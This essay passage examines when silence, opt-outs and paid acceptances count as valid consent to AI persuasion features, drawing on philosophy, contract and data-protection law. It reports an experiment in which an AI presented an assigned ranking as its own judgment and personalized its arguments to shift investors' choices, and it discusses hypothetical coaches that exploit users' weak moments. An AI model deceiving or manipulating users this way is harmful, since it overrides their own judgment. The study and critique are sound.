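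Simmons accepts that silence can be a real sign of consent. At the end of a board meeting, the chairman announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at 8:00 instead of the usual Thursday, and asks, "Any objections?" Nobody speaks. The members have agreed to the change as fully as if they had shouted "aye," provided that none of them was asleep or failed to hear. Simmons gives five conditions for reading silence this way:

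1. It is perfectly clear that consent is called for, and the person is aware of this.
2. There is a definite and reasonably long period for objections, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person can tell when that period ends.
4. The means of objecting are reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

Suppose a grocery app adds a feature that lets its AI assistant learn when a user tends to buy on impulse, and argue for sponsored brands at those times. The company turns the feature on for everyone on June 1, sends an email headed "Your assistant just got smarter," and puts an off switch in the settings.

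Users who never opened the email fail the first condition. Those who did open it probably fail too, because the heading announces an improvement and contains no request. The company also allowed no time for objections, since the feature was running before anyone could read about it. The company could fix both problems by sending a message on June 1 in which it describes the feature, includes a "No" button, and explains that it will treat silence until June 15 as a yes.

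Without a deadline, a user's silence never counts as agreement, because the company can't tell a user who has decided to keep the feature from one who means to look at it next week. The deadline may seem unfriendly beside the usual promise that users can change their settings at any time, but that promise is valuable, and the company should still keep it after June 15.

Simmons illustrates the fourth condition with a board whose members may object only by performing a perfect back handspring. Software companies have subtler obstacles. Guo and Wei (2026), in *The Privacy Placebo*, measure the effort that a consent banner demands before a user can reach an option other than accepting. They add up four quantities:

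PSI = D/vh + T + F + H

Here D/vh is the distance scrolled, in screen heights, T is the time in seconds, F is the number of times keyboard navigation loops, and H is the number of hidden controls the user has to uncover. An auditor can weight the four terms differently. Guo and Wei designed the index for banners, but it works for a settings menu too. If the grocery app's switch is three screens down, inside two collapsed menus, and takes eight seconds to reach, it scores 3 + 8 + 0 + 2 = 13. A "No" button in the message itself, reachable in one second, scores 1. A low score shows only that refusing is easy, since the index does not measure whether anyone understood the question.

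The fifth condition rules out only severe penalties for objecting. Simmons thinks silence still counts if a board member kept quiet out of nervousness, or for fear that the chairman wouldn't give him a lift to the station. It doesn't count if objectors lose their jobs and go to prison. So a user's silence could still count if switching off the feature meant losing a small coupon, but it might not if it meant losing the only account that lets them buy food on credit. Simmons isn't sure whether to call silence under such a severe threat "not consent" or "consent that doesn't bind," but either way it gives the company no permission.

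The only case in which these conditions do not have to hold is when the person confirms that they mean their silence as consent. For example, a user could tell an assistant, "If I don't answer within an hour, go ahead and reorder the coffee." Her silence then means consent because she said it would, but only to reordering the coffee. Similarly, agreeing to general terms does not cover every kind of influence.

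### Rival views of tacit consent

Joseph Raz thought that Simmons asked too much of the consenting person's intentions. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* explains that someone who enters a park after seeing a notice of its rules usually intends to enjoy the park, not to take on an obligation. On Raz's view, she consents if she acts, or fails to act, believing that this will change what others may do, that it will do so because she has that belief, and that observers will understand it this way. A grocery shopper who reads the June 1 message and carries on could therefore consent without wanting to give the company permission, though a shopper who never saw the message still could not.

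Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends Locke by treating tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which contrary evidence can rebut. This version is probably the most useful for reviewing a company's records. If the company properly informed its users about a feature, it may at first presume that those who stayed silent agreed, but it must drop that presumption when its own tests show that most of them never noticed the feature.

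In *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy*, Cíbik (2022) defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent, which favors the company even more. The definition is part of a theory of when governments are legitimate, and applying it to products would be risky. Citizens generally know that they have a government, but a user may not know that a feature exists, in which case she can't dissent from it.

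### Silence in contract law and in *Planet49*

In contract law, too, silence does not normally count as acceptance. In the English case *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), a man offered to buy his nephew's horse and wrote that if he heard no more, he would consider it his for £30 15s. The nephew never answered, although he meant to sell and told an auctioneer to keep the horse out of a sale. The auctioneer sold it by mistake, and the uncle sued the auctioneer. The uncle lost because he could not make his nephew's silence count as acceptance. The nephew's private willingness to sell did not change this, and Simmons makes the same point about people who would have said yes.

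American law recognizes some exceptions, set out in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. Silence can be acceptance when someone takes the benefit of a service after a reasonable chance to reject it, with reason to know that the provider expects payment. It can also be acceptance when the other side has said that silence will count and the silent person intends it to, or when the two have dealt with each other in a way that makes it reasonable to expect the silent person to speak up if they don't accept. The last exception covers a shopper who reorders coffee every month by staying silent. The grocery company might appeal to the first exception, since its users do benefit from the assistant's help, but they had no reason to know that the company expected to influence them at their weakest moments in return.

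European data-protection law is stricter. In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a pre-ticked box that an online gaming company used in a promotional lottery in Germany in 2013. To enter, people had to tick a box allowing sponsors to contact them with offers. A second box, already ticked, allowed the company to place cookies that tracked their behavior on its advertising partners' websites. A federation of German consumer organizations sued. An appeal court in Frankfurt sided with the company on the cookies, reasoning that users would realize they could untick the box and that the text was clear enough.

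The CJEU disagreed. It read the legal definition of consent, an "indication" of the person's wishes, as requiring active behavior. It added that nobody can establish objectively whether a person who left the tick in place meant to agree, since they might not have read the text or even noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter the lottery did not count as consent either, because consent has to relate specifically to the use of data in question. The preamble to the current General Data Protection Regulation is more explicit, stating that "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity" should not constitute consent.

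The Frankfurt judges seem to have pictured an attentive user who sees the box and leaves it ticked on purpose. Such users exist, and their silence might even meet Simmons's conditions. The CJEU asked what a company can know about all of its users from pre-ticked boxes left unchanged, which is the better question for anyone who has to rely on the records. Its rule misses the consent of people who deliberately left the tick in place, but they lose little, because they can tick an empty box in a second.

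*Planet49* doesn't settle whether a company may leave an AI persuasion feature on by default, because the ruling concerns stored information and personal data, not influence as such. *Behavioural Sciences and the Regulation of Privacy on the Internet* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2015) also explains that consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. A company might argue that it has another ground. But in the European Union, a company that relies on consent to process the data can't use the user's failure to turn the feature off as evidence of that consent.

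### How many silent users are unwilling

A hypothetical example illustrates the CJEU's practical worry. An app switches on a persuasion feature for all of its 1,000 users, 400 of whom would refuse it if asked plainly. If only a quarter of those 400 notice the feature, and half of those 100 manage to turn it off, 50 users opt out and 950 remain silent. Of the silent users, 350, or 37 percent, would have refused if asked.

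If 95 percent of the objectors notice and 95 percent of those manage to opt out, 361 leave. About 39 of the 639 users who stay silent, or 6 percent, are then unwilling. The table adds two cases in which the company has fixed only one of the problems.

| Objectors who notice | Of those, how many manage to opt out | Opt-outs | Silent users | Unwilling among the silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 50 | 950 | 350 (37%) |
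| 25% | 100% | 100 | 900 | 300 (33%) |
| 95% | 50% | 190 | 810 | 210 (26%) |
| 95% | 95% | 361 | 639 | 39 (6%) |

If *r* is the share of users who would refuse, *n* the share of these objectors who notice, and *m* the share of objectors who, having noticed, manage to opt out, then the share of silent users who object is *r*(1 − *nm*) / (1 − *rnm*). When *r* is 40 percent, *n* and *m* must both reach about 91 percent to bring that share down to 10 percent.

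In the top row, 40 percent of users were unwilling before anyone had a chance to opt out. Learning that a particular user stayed silent lowers the estimated chance that she is unwilling only to 37 percent, so her silence is very weak evidence of agreement. Yet the company would see that just 5 percent of users had opted out and might take this as a sign of approval. In the bottom row, 36 percent opt out, which looks like a failure on a dashboard, but the remaining users' silence is much stronger evidence that they agree.

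These percentages also overstate how many silent users consented, because they count all 600 users who would have agreed if asked as if they had agreed. On Simmons's account, a user has to know that consent is in question. If the 600 willing users notice the feature at the same rate as the objectors, only 150 of them know about it in the top row, so at most 150 of the 950 silent users (16 percent) have given tacit consent. In the bottom row, the figure is at most 570 of 639 (89 percent).

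A company can find out which row it is closest to by asking a random sample of its silent users a plain question, with neither answer selected in advance. If 74 out of 200 say no, the company is close to the top row and should stop treating silence as permission.

### What defaults and dark patterns do

Experiments on defaults show that much of people's apparent agreement can come from how a choice is set up. Across 58 studies with 73,675 participants, people were more likely to end up with an option when researchers had preselected it, with an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. An effect of that size would turn an even split into a majority of roughly three to one.

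White (2021) points out in *The Limits of Defaults* that almost all the variation between these studies (98 percent, by the usual measure) reflects real differences rather than chance. Many studies found no effect or a negative one, and the positive effects ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. The average therefore can't be used to work out how many of a given app's silent users kept a setting because it was the default.

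Part of the variation depends on how long people have to decide. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, and a meta-analysis that added four pilot studies. The default's advantage grew when people had to decide quickly and was trivial or absent when they had longer. This supports Simmons's demand for a reasonable period. Someone who sees a feature notice flash up while paying for groceries is likely to keep the default. However, extra time can help only people who know they have a decision to make.

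Dark patterns can have a larger effect. These are interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express what they want, or manipulate them. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) reports an experiment in which researchers offered participants a data-protection and identity-theft plan. According to Strahilevitz (2022), 11 percent of the control group accepted it, compared with 26 percent of those who saw mild dark patterns and 42 percent of those who saw aggressive ones. If participants who dropped out are counted as refusals, the last two figures fall to 25 and 37 percent.

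These participants clicked to accept, so they were not strictly silent. But the results show what happens when a company makes refusing harder, which Simmons's fourth condition forbids. If the control group shows what people choose without pressure, about 26 of every 37 people who accepted under the aggressive design would otherwise have declined. Even under the mild design, the figure is 14 of every 25.

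Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues, in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, describe a common argument among skeptics of regulation that motivated consumers can and will protect themselves. If that were true, the people who failed to refuse would mostly be those who did not care much. The argument has some force for a clumsy pop-up that everyone can see, but very little for a default that nobody mentioned, because even a motivated user can't refuse a feature she hasn't noticed. Education may also matter. Luguri and Strahilevitz found less educated people more susceptible to dark patterns, although other researchers have found no link between education and the ability to detect them.

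### Influence that draws no complaint

An experiment from 2026 gives good reason to doubt that users who resent an AI's influence would report lower satisfaction. A company might cite satisfaction surveys, in addition to its opt-out figures, as evidence that users don't resent that influence.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, 240 American adults who had invested in the stock market ranked three anonymized drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI, and then ranked them again. The researchers chose companies that one could reasonably rank in any order. They assigned the AI a ranking in advance, without regard to what the participant thought, and told it to present this ranking as its own judgment. For half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to personal details such as their job, income, age and household. The facts about the companies and the order of the arguments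 stayed the same.

Of the 120 people who heard personalized arguments, 71 changed their ranking (59.2 percent), compared with 42 of the other 120 (35 percent). With personalization, the odds of moving further toward the AI's ranking roughly doubled. Yet the researchers detected no difference in participants' ratings of the quality of the AI's responses, the correctness of its advice, its intelligence, its likeability, two kinds of trust, or their willingness to return. On a seven-point scale, willingness to return averaged 5.29 with personalization and 5.38 without it. The researchers separately varied whether the AI's conversational style matched the participant's personality, and found no reliable effect on decisions.

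The participants gave the AI the same ratings even though they noticed what it was doing. Those who heard personalized arguments were much more likely to report that the AI had tailored its advice to them, and they felt more influenced by it (5.20 against 4.46 on a seven-point scale). So steady ratings are weak evidence of acceptance, even when users can see the influence. People whose first ranking was furthest from the AI's were more likely to change it, although they also rated its advice as less correct.

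These results could also mean that people noticed the influence and did not mind it. The experiment can't rule this out, because nobody asked the participants whether they would have permitted the personalization. It also involved a single short conversation and no real money, and it could have missed small changes in the ratings. Likeability in particular may have dropped slightly. But a company that wants to claim users don't mind would have to ask them directly whether they permit the personalization, because their answers about quality won't show this.

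### When an opt-out is good enough

The best argument for opt-out arrangements starts with the fact that constant requests for permission are tiresome and can defeat their own purpose. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that people tend to click OK on almost any request that pops up on their screens, and Guo and Wei cite earlier research showing that repeated prompts dull attention, an effect often called consent fatigue.

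When users are tired of consent requests, an opt-in can enroll a larger share of unwilling people than a well-designed opt-out. Suppose again that 400 of 1,000 users would refuse the feature if they gave it any thought. The company asks all 1,000 with a pop-up, the ninth that week, and half of the 400 press OK by reflex. If all 600 willing users also press OK, 200 of the 800 recorded acceptances (25 percent) come from unwilling people. With an opt-out that 95 percent of objectors notice and 95 percent of those can use, about 39 unwilling users remain among the 639 enrolled (6 percent). The opt-out is therefore better for securing real agreement in this comparison, even though the pop-up produces a record that looks more like consent.

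To use this argument, a company has to show that its own notice works better than an opt-in request, not just that people ignore pop-ups. That notice needs attention from the same tired users. The weakness of opt-in requests also doesn't prove that the company may go ahead without one. Writing about targeted advertising, Zuiderveen Borgesius concludes instead that if society would be better off without certain practices, lawmakers should consider banning them rather than relying on consent.

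Miller and Wertheimer hold that people need to understand less when the risks are lower. By the same reasoning, more mistakes about who has agreed would be acceptable when the risks are lower. If 39 people receive a daily vocabulary reminder they don't want, each loses a few seconds and can stop it with a tap. But some of them could lose hundreds of dollars if an assistant pressed them to borrow money and they didn't realize in time what it was doing.

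Opt-out is also safer when very few people would object. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 users would refuse a feature. Even with the poor notice and awkward switch in the table's top row, about 18 of the 998 silent users would be unwilling, which is less than 2 percent. Most of the other silent users still wouldn't have consented in Simmons's sense, but the company would rarely be acting against anyone's wishes. It would need evidence that so few users would object, though, because a much larger share of people in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's survey volunteered an objection to AI influence.

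The vocabulary reminder is therefore a fair candidate for an opt-out. It helps the user learn a language, which is why she came, and the app can announce it a week ahead in a message with a "No" button. The grocery app's feature is a poor candidate even with a perfect notice, because it serves the sponsors, exploits moments of weakness and costs the user money. Its company also has less excuse than most for relying on silence, since the assistant already talks to the user every time she shops and could ask her once, plainly, and wait for an answer.

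## Opting in when income or services depend on it

A plain question and a clear yes solve the problem of silence, but people sometimes say yes because they can't afford to say no.

Suppose Ines drives for a ride-hailing platform and has earned about $700 a week for two years. In March the platform lowers its rates, and her pay for the same 40 hours falls to $560. In April it offers an extra $140 a week to drivers who accept an AI coach. Like the courier's coach described earlier, the coach will learn when Ines tends to stop work and persuade her to continue. It will also try to make late weekend shifts a habit. The platform explains all this plainly. Ines dislikes the idea but accepts because her rent, food and car payments come to $620 a week.

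Ines is competent, she understood the request, and she said yes. Whether her acceptance is valid consent depends on whether it was voluntary, and philosophers disagree about how much her need for the money affects whether it was voluntary.

### Why need alone does not cancel consent

Most philosophers and bioethicists who have written about paying research participants think the payments do not coerce anyone. The usual reason comes from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book on coercion remains the starting point for work on the subject, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*. In the version that Millum and Garnett quote from Wertheimer and Miller, A's proposal coerces B in a way that invalidates B's consent only if A proposes to violate B's rights, or to leave an obligation to B unfulfilled, unless B agrees. B must also have no reasonable alternative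 to agreeing.

An armed robber's demand meets both conditions. Millum and Garnett contrast the robber with a surgeon who tells a patient with appendicitis that he will probably die without an operation. The patient has no more choice than the robber's victim, and the surgeon may even charge him a fee. But she isn't proposing to violate his rights, so his consent is valid. The best argument against treating need as coercion is that if desperate need were enough to invalidate consent, a surgeon could never get valid consent from the patients who most need her help.

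A genuine offer can't meet the first condition for coercion, because it gives a person a new option without taking away anything she was entitled to. *Payment for research participation* (Wertheimer and Miller, 2008) therefore concludes that paying people to join a study is never coercive, though it may sometimes be an undue inducement.

Many people who work in research ethics disagree. Largent, Grady, Miller and Wertheimer surveyed review-board members, researchers and others in 2012. Of those who responded, 82 percent thought a payment would be coercive if it left participants feeling they had no reasonable alternative to taking part, and 65 percent thought it would be coercive if participants would not have joined without it. The second view can't be right, since it would make almost every job coercive. The first is harder to dismiss, and several philosophers have tried to work out what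 is true in it.

### Worse off than what?

The standard account's first condition is harder to apply than it seems, because it isn't clear whether the platform has made Ines an offer or a threat. The platform has told her that she will get $700 if she accepts the coach and $560 if she refuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method for telling offers from threats, which compares the outcome she likes less, $560, with a baseline, the situation she would otherwise be in. If $560 is worse than the baseline, the platform has made a threat, so the answer depends entirely on which baseline one picks.

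| Baseline | Weekly pay | What refusing costs her | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her pay in the week before the April proposal | $560 | Nothing | Offer |
| Her pay before the March cut | $700 | $140 | Threat |
| What the platform owes her, if it promised $700 until December | $700 | $140 that is hers by right | Threat |
| What the platform owes her, if her contract lets it change rates with notice | $560 | Nothing | Offer |

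A larger bonus wouldn't change these results. If the platform paid Ines $200 for accepting the coach, she would earn $760, but refusing would still leave her with $560. Philosophers use the term "throffer" for a proposal that combines a benefit for agreeing with a loss for refusing, and by this method it counts as a threat.

Robert Nozick raised the baseline problem in a 1969 essay that began the modern debate. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer when compared with what normally happens, but a threat when compared with what morality requires, which is no beatings and no slavery. Nozick thought that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, so on this view the proposal is a threat.

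In another of Nozick's cases, a dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 now also demands that he do an unpleasant task. The addict prefers the normal course of events to the morally required one, in which he would get no drugs, so this too is a threat. By the same rule, Ines faces a threat, since she would rather have her old pay as the baseline.

This rule counts too many proposals as coercive. Harry Frankfurt objected that comparing a proposal with what someone normally does would make a shopkeeper's price rise a threat, when it is only a less attractive offer. The platform could make the same argument about its March rates. Preferences are also an unreliable guide. People would prefer free electricity, but that doesn't make it coercive for a utility to disconnect customers who refuse to pay.

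Wertheimer's baseline is what a person ought to have, which often means what she has a right to. Ines's rights depend on her contract. If the platform promised her $700 until December, the $140 already belongs to her, and the platform is threatening to keep it unless she accepts the coach. If her contract allows rate changes on two weeks' notice and the platform gave that notice, its proposal is an offer, however badly she needs the money. An advantage of this baseline is that a company can't shift it by waiting. If the baseline were always last month's pay, any employer could turn a threat into an offer by cutting wages and waiting a few weeks.

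The same approach works for services. Suppose a benefits office pays Ines's brother $250 a week while he looks for a job, then says it will stop paying unless he accepts an AI assistant that tries to change which jobs he wants. If the law already entitles him to the money without that condition, this is a threat, even if the office calls it a new program. A private company makes him an offer if it gives him a free job-search assistant on the condition that he lets it try to change which jobs he wants, unless the company has already promised him the service.

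The weakness of this approach is that people have to agree about rights before they can agree about coercion. Someone who believes that platforms owe full-time drivers a living wage will see a threat where the platform sees an offer, and the definition can't settle the dispute.

The account may also miss some threats. Kiener (2019), in *Consent, Threats, and Offers*, describes a researcher, Roger, who threatens to report Peter's drug crimes to the police unless Peter joins a clinical trial. Reporting the crimes wouldn't violate Peter's rights, yet his consent seems clearly invalid. In a second case, the police are already investigating Peter, and Roger offers to destroy evidence if Peter enrolls. Kiener thinks this consent is invalid too, although Roger has made a genuine offer.

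The blackmail case is convincing. The other case is less so, because destroying evidence is wrong whatever Peter agrees to, and this may be why the deal looks invalid. Millum and Garnett's *Response to Open Peer Commentaries* (2020) answers that blackmail is an old difficulty for the rights-based account and that its defenders may be able to solve it. Kiener's *Coercion* describes one possible solution, which is to count an otherwise legitimate act as an illegitimate threat when it has no proper connection to the demand. For example, the platform may be entitled to suspend Ines for once letting her sister drive on her account. If it offers to overlook this if she accepts the coach, it is using a safety rule to get permission for something unrelated to safety.

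### When the company also keeps better options away

Some philosophers argue that a real offer can still coerce. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) imagines a factory owner who kidnaps a man and abandons him on an island. The next day the kidnapper offers him a job in his factory there that is terrible but better than starving. The owner of the only other factory on the island, who had no part in the kidnapping, makes him an equally bad offer. Zimmerman grants that both owners exploit the man but thinks only the kidnapper coerces him.

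Zimmerman therefore considers a wage offer coercive when a better starting position is feasible, the worker would strongly prefer it, and the person offering the job actively prevents her from having it. Suppose a rival app would pay Ines $690 a week without a coach. If her platform suspends drivers who work for rivals, it keeps her from a better position she could otherwise reach, and its $140 resembles the kidnapper's job. If no rival exists and she is free to leave, the platform is more like the other factory owner.

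It is less clear whether the pay cut itself prevents Ines from having something better. Zimmerman discusses a dictator who takes away his subjects' civil rights and then returns them one by one as rewards for unpleasant tasks. The platform also took something away and offered it back on a condition. But the dictator's subjects had a right to what they lost, and Zimmerman wants to explain coercion without relying on rights. He thinks coercion is wrong because it makes people less free, and that a definition based on rights leaves this out.

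Alexander argues in *Zimmerman on Coercive Wage Offers* that the theory can't do without rights. An employer who pays him $10,000 a week to teach also prevents him from writing checks on its bank account, which he would like even better. Without some further limit, every job offer would be coercive. Alexander suggests asking whether the worker would have had the better option if the employer had never existed. He sees this as the only way to draw the limit without appealing to rights or to the unhelpful difference between acts and omissions. He doubts that the test can show whether capitalism as a whole is coercive, but it is useful for a single company. If the platform had never existed, Ines would not have had its $700, so the cut alone is a failure to provide. But the ban on rival apps prevents her from taking the $690, which she could have taken if the platform had never existed.

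Zimmerman's examples suggest that the reason for the cut also matters. One prosecutor charges a suspect with heroin trafficking because he believes he can prove it, and only later thinks of offering a plea bargain. Another has a weak case and brings the same charge to frighten the suspect into a bargain. Zimmerman judges that only the second prosecutor's offer is coercive, though he is unsure whether intentions always matter. A platform that cut every driver's rate by 20 percent because fares had fallen, and only later thought of offering the coach, resembles the first prosecutor. If a January memo shows that managers planned the cut to make drivers accept the coach, then the cut and the bonus were one proposal, made to a driver who earned $700. It would then be reasonable to judge that proposal against the $700 and call it a threat, even if her contract allowed the cut.

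A later article with the same title as Zimmerman's, *Coercive Wage Offers*, observes that few dealings between a single employer and an employee are coercive by tests like these, though there might be more coercion in how an economy restricts access to land and capital. If every platform in the city pays $560 and none of them arranged this, Ines's position may be unjust even if her platform hasn't coerced her.

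The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg thought an offer could be coercive even if the person making it had no control over the other's predicament. In his best-known case, which Kiener recounts, a millionaire offers to pay for life-saving treatment for a poor woman's child if she has sex with him. He did not cause the illness or her poverty. Feinberg considered the offer coercive because the millionaire arranges her options so that she must comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence.

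Almost everyone finds the millionaire's offer repugnant, but Feinberg's explanation is hard to turn into a general test because he measures coercion largely by the pressure a person feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, by this measure, an extremely tempting offer to someone who is already comfortable could be coercive, and so could a threat to pat someone on the back, if that person dreaded it enough. A company that asks 10,000 people for permission can't measure what each of them feels, but it can find out what they would be left with if they refused.

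### Valid consent with a loss of freedom

Millum and Garnett try to explain why such offers are troubling without concluding that they invalidate consent. They accept Wertheimer and Miller's test for coercion that undermines consent, but think that people also use the word "coercion" for something else, which they call "coercion as subjection." It means having to serve another person's purposes instead of one's own. Someone who agrees to an offer is in this position when all of the following are true:

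- She agrees because this is her only way to avoid something that she considers unacceptably bad.
- The other party got her to agree by helping to make this her only way out. Making the offer can be enough.
- The other party has aims in getting her to agree that are not also among her own effective reasons for agreeing.

Their main example is a trial of a blood-pressure drug in a low-income African country. The company offers participants $100, and most of them live on less than a dollar a day. The money could feed their children or pay off debts, and they have no other way to get it. The researchers want data, while the participants want to escape dire poverty. Millum and Garnett conclude that most of those who enroll are probably subjected to the researchers' will, even though their consent is valid.

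In the other case, an American medical center pays $5,000 to healthy volunteers, mostly college students, for an influenza study. They stay in the hospital for up to ten days and undergo invasive tests. This payment is fifty times as large, and few of the students would take part without it. Yet Millum and Garnett think it is unlikely to be coercive in either sense, because coercion depends on how bad the alternative is rather than how good the offer is. A student who says no might have to borrow more or take a dull job, but would not usually face anything unacceptable.

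Sharing a purpose can also remove the problem. Millum and Garnett describe patients with a fatal neurological disease who join an early drug trial with little hope of benefit. They have no good alternative, but many of them want to help future patients, as the researchers do, so the purpose they serve is also their own.

In this view, subjection is a harm that a review board should weigh along with a study's other harms and benefits. For example, a study might give uninsured people with HIV life-saving treatment and collect samples from them for research into immune disorders, which some of them don't care about. These patients have to serve the researchers' purposes to stay alive, but the study is clearly permissible and probably admirable.

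However, a net benefit does not justify every part of an arrangement. A researcher can't add a speculative liver biopsy to a good study just because the participants would still benefit overall, and a platform can't add emotional pressure to a coach just because drivers would still rather have the money.

Ines needs $620 a week, so refusing leaves her $60 short. At her new rate of $14 an hour, she would have to work a little over four more hours to make that up. If she can get those hours and bear them, she has an acceptable alternative, and the platform hasn't coerced her in either sense. If she already drives until she is too tired to be safe, or has to be home for a child, she may have accepted because she could lose her apartment. The platform wants longer hours and she wants to pay the rent, so this would be coercion as subjection.

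Millum and Garnett suggest three remedies, all of which a platform could adapt:

- **Acceptable alternatives.** Researchers can recruit people who could comfortably say no, although this denies the money to those who need it most. The platform has a better option, which is to restore the $700 for everyone and ask about the coach separately.
- **Shared goals.** Researchers can recruit people who care about the research. The platform could let Ines choose what the coach is for, such as earning the same amount in fewer hours.
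- **Ample benefits.** Researchers can pay more. The ethics committee in the African case wanted to reduce the $100, which would have left participants just as desperate and with less money. For Ines, $140 only restores her old pay and adds a coach she doesn't want, so ample compensation would have to be well above that. Very large rewards raise a separate worry about judgment.

Critics attacked Millum and Garnett's account of coercion as subjection from opposite directions. London (2019), in *Freedom From Subjection to the Will of Others*, thinks it is too lenient on researchers. If people have a right not to be subjected to another's will, this kind of coercion violates that right and so undermines consent. Even if there is no such right, consent is supposed to be free, and Millum and Garnett admit that subjection is a kind of unfreedom. London also doubts that a just society should let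 its institutions routinely put vulnerable people in this position.

Millum and Garnett replied that a right against subjection would make the HIV study flatly impermissible, which seems wrong. They added that hardly anyone makes a decision with perfect autonomy, so a theory of consent needs a criterion for which shortcomings matter. They allow that some extreme cases might violate rights and invalidate consent. Their reply is a strong defense of individual offers made to people in need, but it is weaker against London's point about institutions. A lawmaker deciding whether any platform may tie ordinary pay to an AI coach could forbid this without leaving drivers with nothing, because the law could require platforms to pay the same rate whether or not drivers accept the coach.

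Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch, in *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?*, think the account finds coercion where there is none. Most people must work to survive, and we don't usually say that a reasonable job takes away their freedom just because they don't share the employer's goals. In their view, researchers help to make an offer someone's only way out only if they removed the alternatives themselves. Millum and Garnett disagree, saying that taking advantage of an existing lack of options is enough, because the offer itself creates the one way out.

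The comparison with ordinary work is a good reason not to see coercion everywhere. But Largent and colleagues also rely on ethics review, which Ines's coach may never have gone through.

### "Freely given" consent in data-protection law

European data-protection law sets a much stricter test for acceptances like Ines's than the standard philosophical account does. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law since 2018, consent to the use of personal data must be "freely given." According to its preamble, consent is not free if a person can't refuse or withdraw it "without detriment." The preamble also advises against relying on consent where there is a "clear imbalance" between the parties, especially when one of them is a public authority, as is clearly the case with Ines's brother and the benefits office.

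The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, applied this to employment in guidelines from 2020. It considers employees unlikely to feel able to refuse an employer's request without fearing the consequences. Employers can therefore rely on consent only in exceptional cases, when refusing has no adverse consequences. In the Board's example, an employer wants to let a film crew record part of an office. Staff who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building during filming, and nobody penalizes them.

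By this standard, the platform's request easily fails because refusing costs Ines $140 a week. It doesn't matter whether she had a right to the money. The European Union's 2024 directive on platform work protects workers' personal data even if they are self-employed, as the platform may argue Ines is. According to its preamble, platforms should not rely on workers' consent to process their personal data, because of the imbalance of power between them. The directive also bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, which would rule out some kinds of coaching altogether. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write these rules into national law.

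A platform that can't rely on consent might claim that it needs the data to carry out its contract with the driver. The earlier privacy directive had a similar provision, and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that "necessary" there means more than useful or profitable. A platform that paid Ines for two years without a coach would struggle to show that it now needs one to carry out her contract.

Like the ruling in *Planet49*, these rules cover personal data rather than influence as such. They also invalidate the consent of some drivers who do want the coach. But the platform can easily avoid this problem by offering the coach with no money tied to it, so that anyone who wants it can still have it.

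### What a study of unemployed people found

People who lack money may not always feel unable to refuse. In *A Value-Driven Approach to the Online Consent Conundrum*, van Schaik and Renaud (2025) compared how unemployed and employed people think about online consent forms. They chose unemployed people partly because refusing might not be feasible for someone whose income depends on agreeing.

Van Schaik and Renaud first interviewed thirteen unemployed people in the United Kingdom. One described using a free service as making "a deal with the devil," in which a person who wants the service has to hand over their data. From these interviews, they drew up five things people want from a consent form: control, fairness, less uncertainty, protection from losses, and little effort. They then asked 102 unemployed and 102 employed people to compare these two at a time.

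Employed and unemployed participants both cared most about keeping the effort low and ranked control and fairness low. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups on any of the five factors. This doesn't show that unemployed people consent as freely as everyone else, because participants judged what matters in consent forms in general, and nobody offered them income or a service to see whether they could refuse. Employment is also a rough measure of need, since an unemployed person may have savings and an employed one may be behind on the rent. Only about a third of participants gave answers that met the usual standard of consistency, although the ranking was similar under a looser one.

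Van Schaik and Renaud suggest that people may be too worn down by frequent and demanding forms to insist on control, so its low ranking doesn't show that they are happy to give it up. They also suggest that low expectations could explain why fairness ranked so low.

### Facts that decide a real case

Suppose a regulator is reviewing acceptances from 500 drivers on Ines's platform. The regulator should first read the contracts and rate notices, because they show whether the platform was already obliged to pay the $140. If it was, and a driver could not reasonably do without the money or recover it in time, even the standard account treats his acceptance as invalid. A driver who could have refused and quickly recovered the money through a complaint is in a different position, though the platform still wronged him by withholding it.

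If the contracts allow the cut, the regulator needs to know why the platform made it. Planning documents, the dates of the two decisions and the fares from that period should show whether the cut had its own business reason. She should also look for rules that keep drivers away from rival apps, and for penalties the platform offers to waive if drivers accept the coach. Evidence of any of these is a good reason not to treat acceptance as consent when drivers had no reasonable alternative, even if the platform broke no promise.

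She then needs to know what refusing would have meant for the drivers. Suppose 400 of the 500 live on their platform earnings, and 368 of them (92 percent) accepted the coach. Of the 100 who have another job, 30 accepted. At that 30 percent rate, only 120 of the dependent drivers would have accepted. So up to 248 of the 398 acceptances, or 62 percent, may be due to dependence on the money. The true number could be lower, because people who drive full time may also have more use for a coach.

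A high number would not by itself make these acceptances invalid, just as a patient's fear of dying does not invalidate consent to surgery. The drivers' consent is probably valid if the platform owed them nothing more, had an honest reason for the cut and left them free to work elsewhere. But the platform would know from a high number that many drivers are serving its purposes because they have to, which is a good reason to offer them a real choice. It could pay every driver $700 for a month, whether or not they use the coach, and see who still wants it.

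## When a reward is too attractive

Unlike Ines, who accepted her AI coach because she needed the money, Marta has a steady job and some savings. An investment app offers her $1,000 to use its AI coach for six months. The app clearly explains that the coach will spend about twenty minutes a day with her and try to make trading a daily habit, and that about one user in ten loses $4,000 during the program while the rest roughly break even. Marta presses "accept" because of the $1,000 and would not have tried the coach without it.

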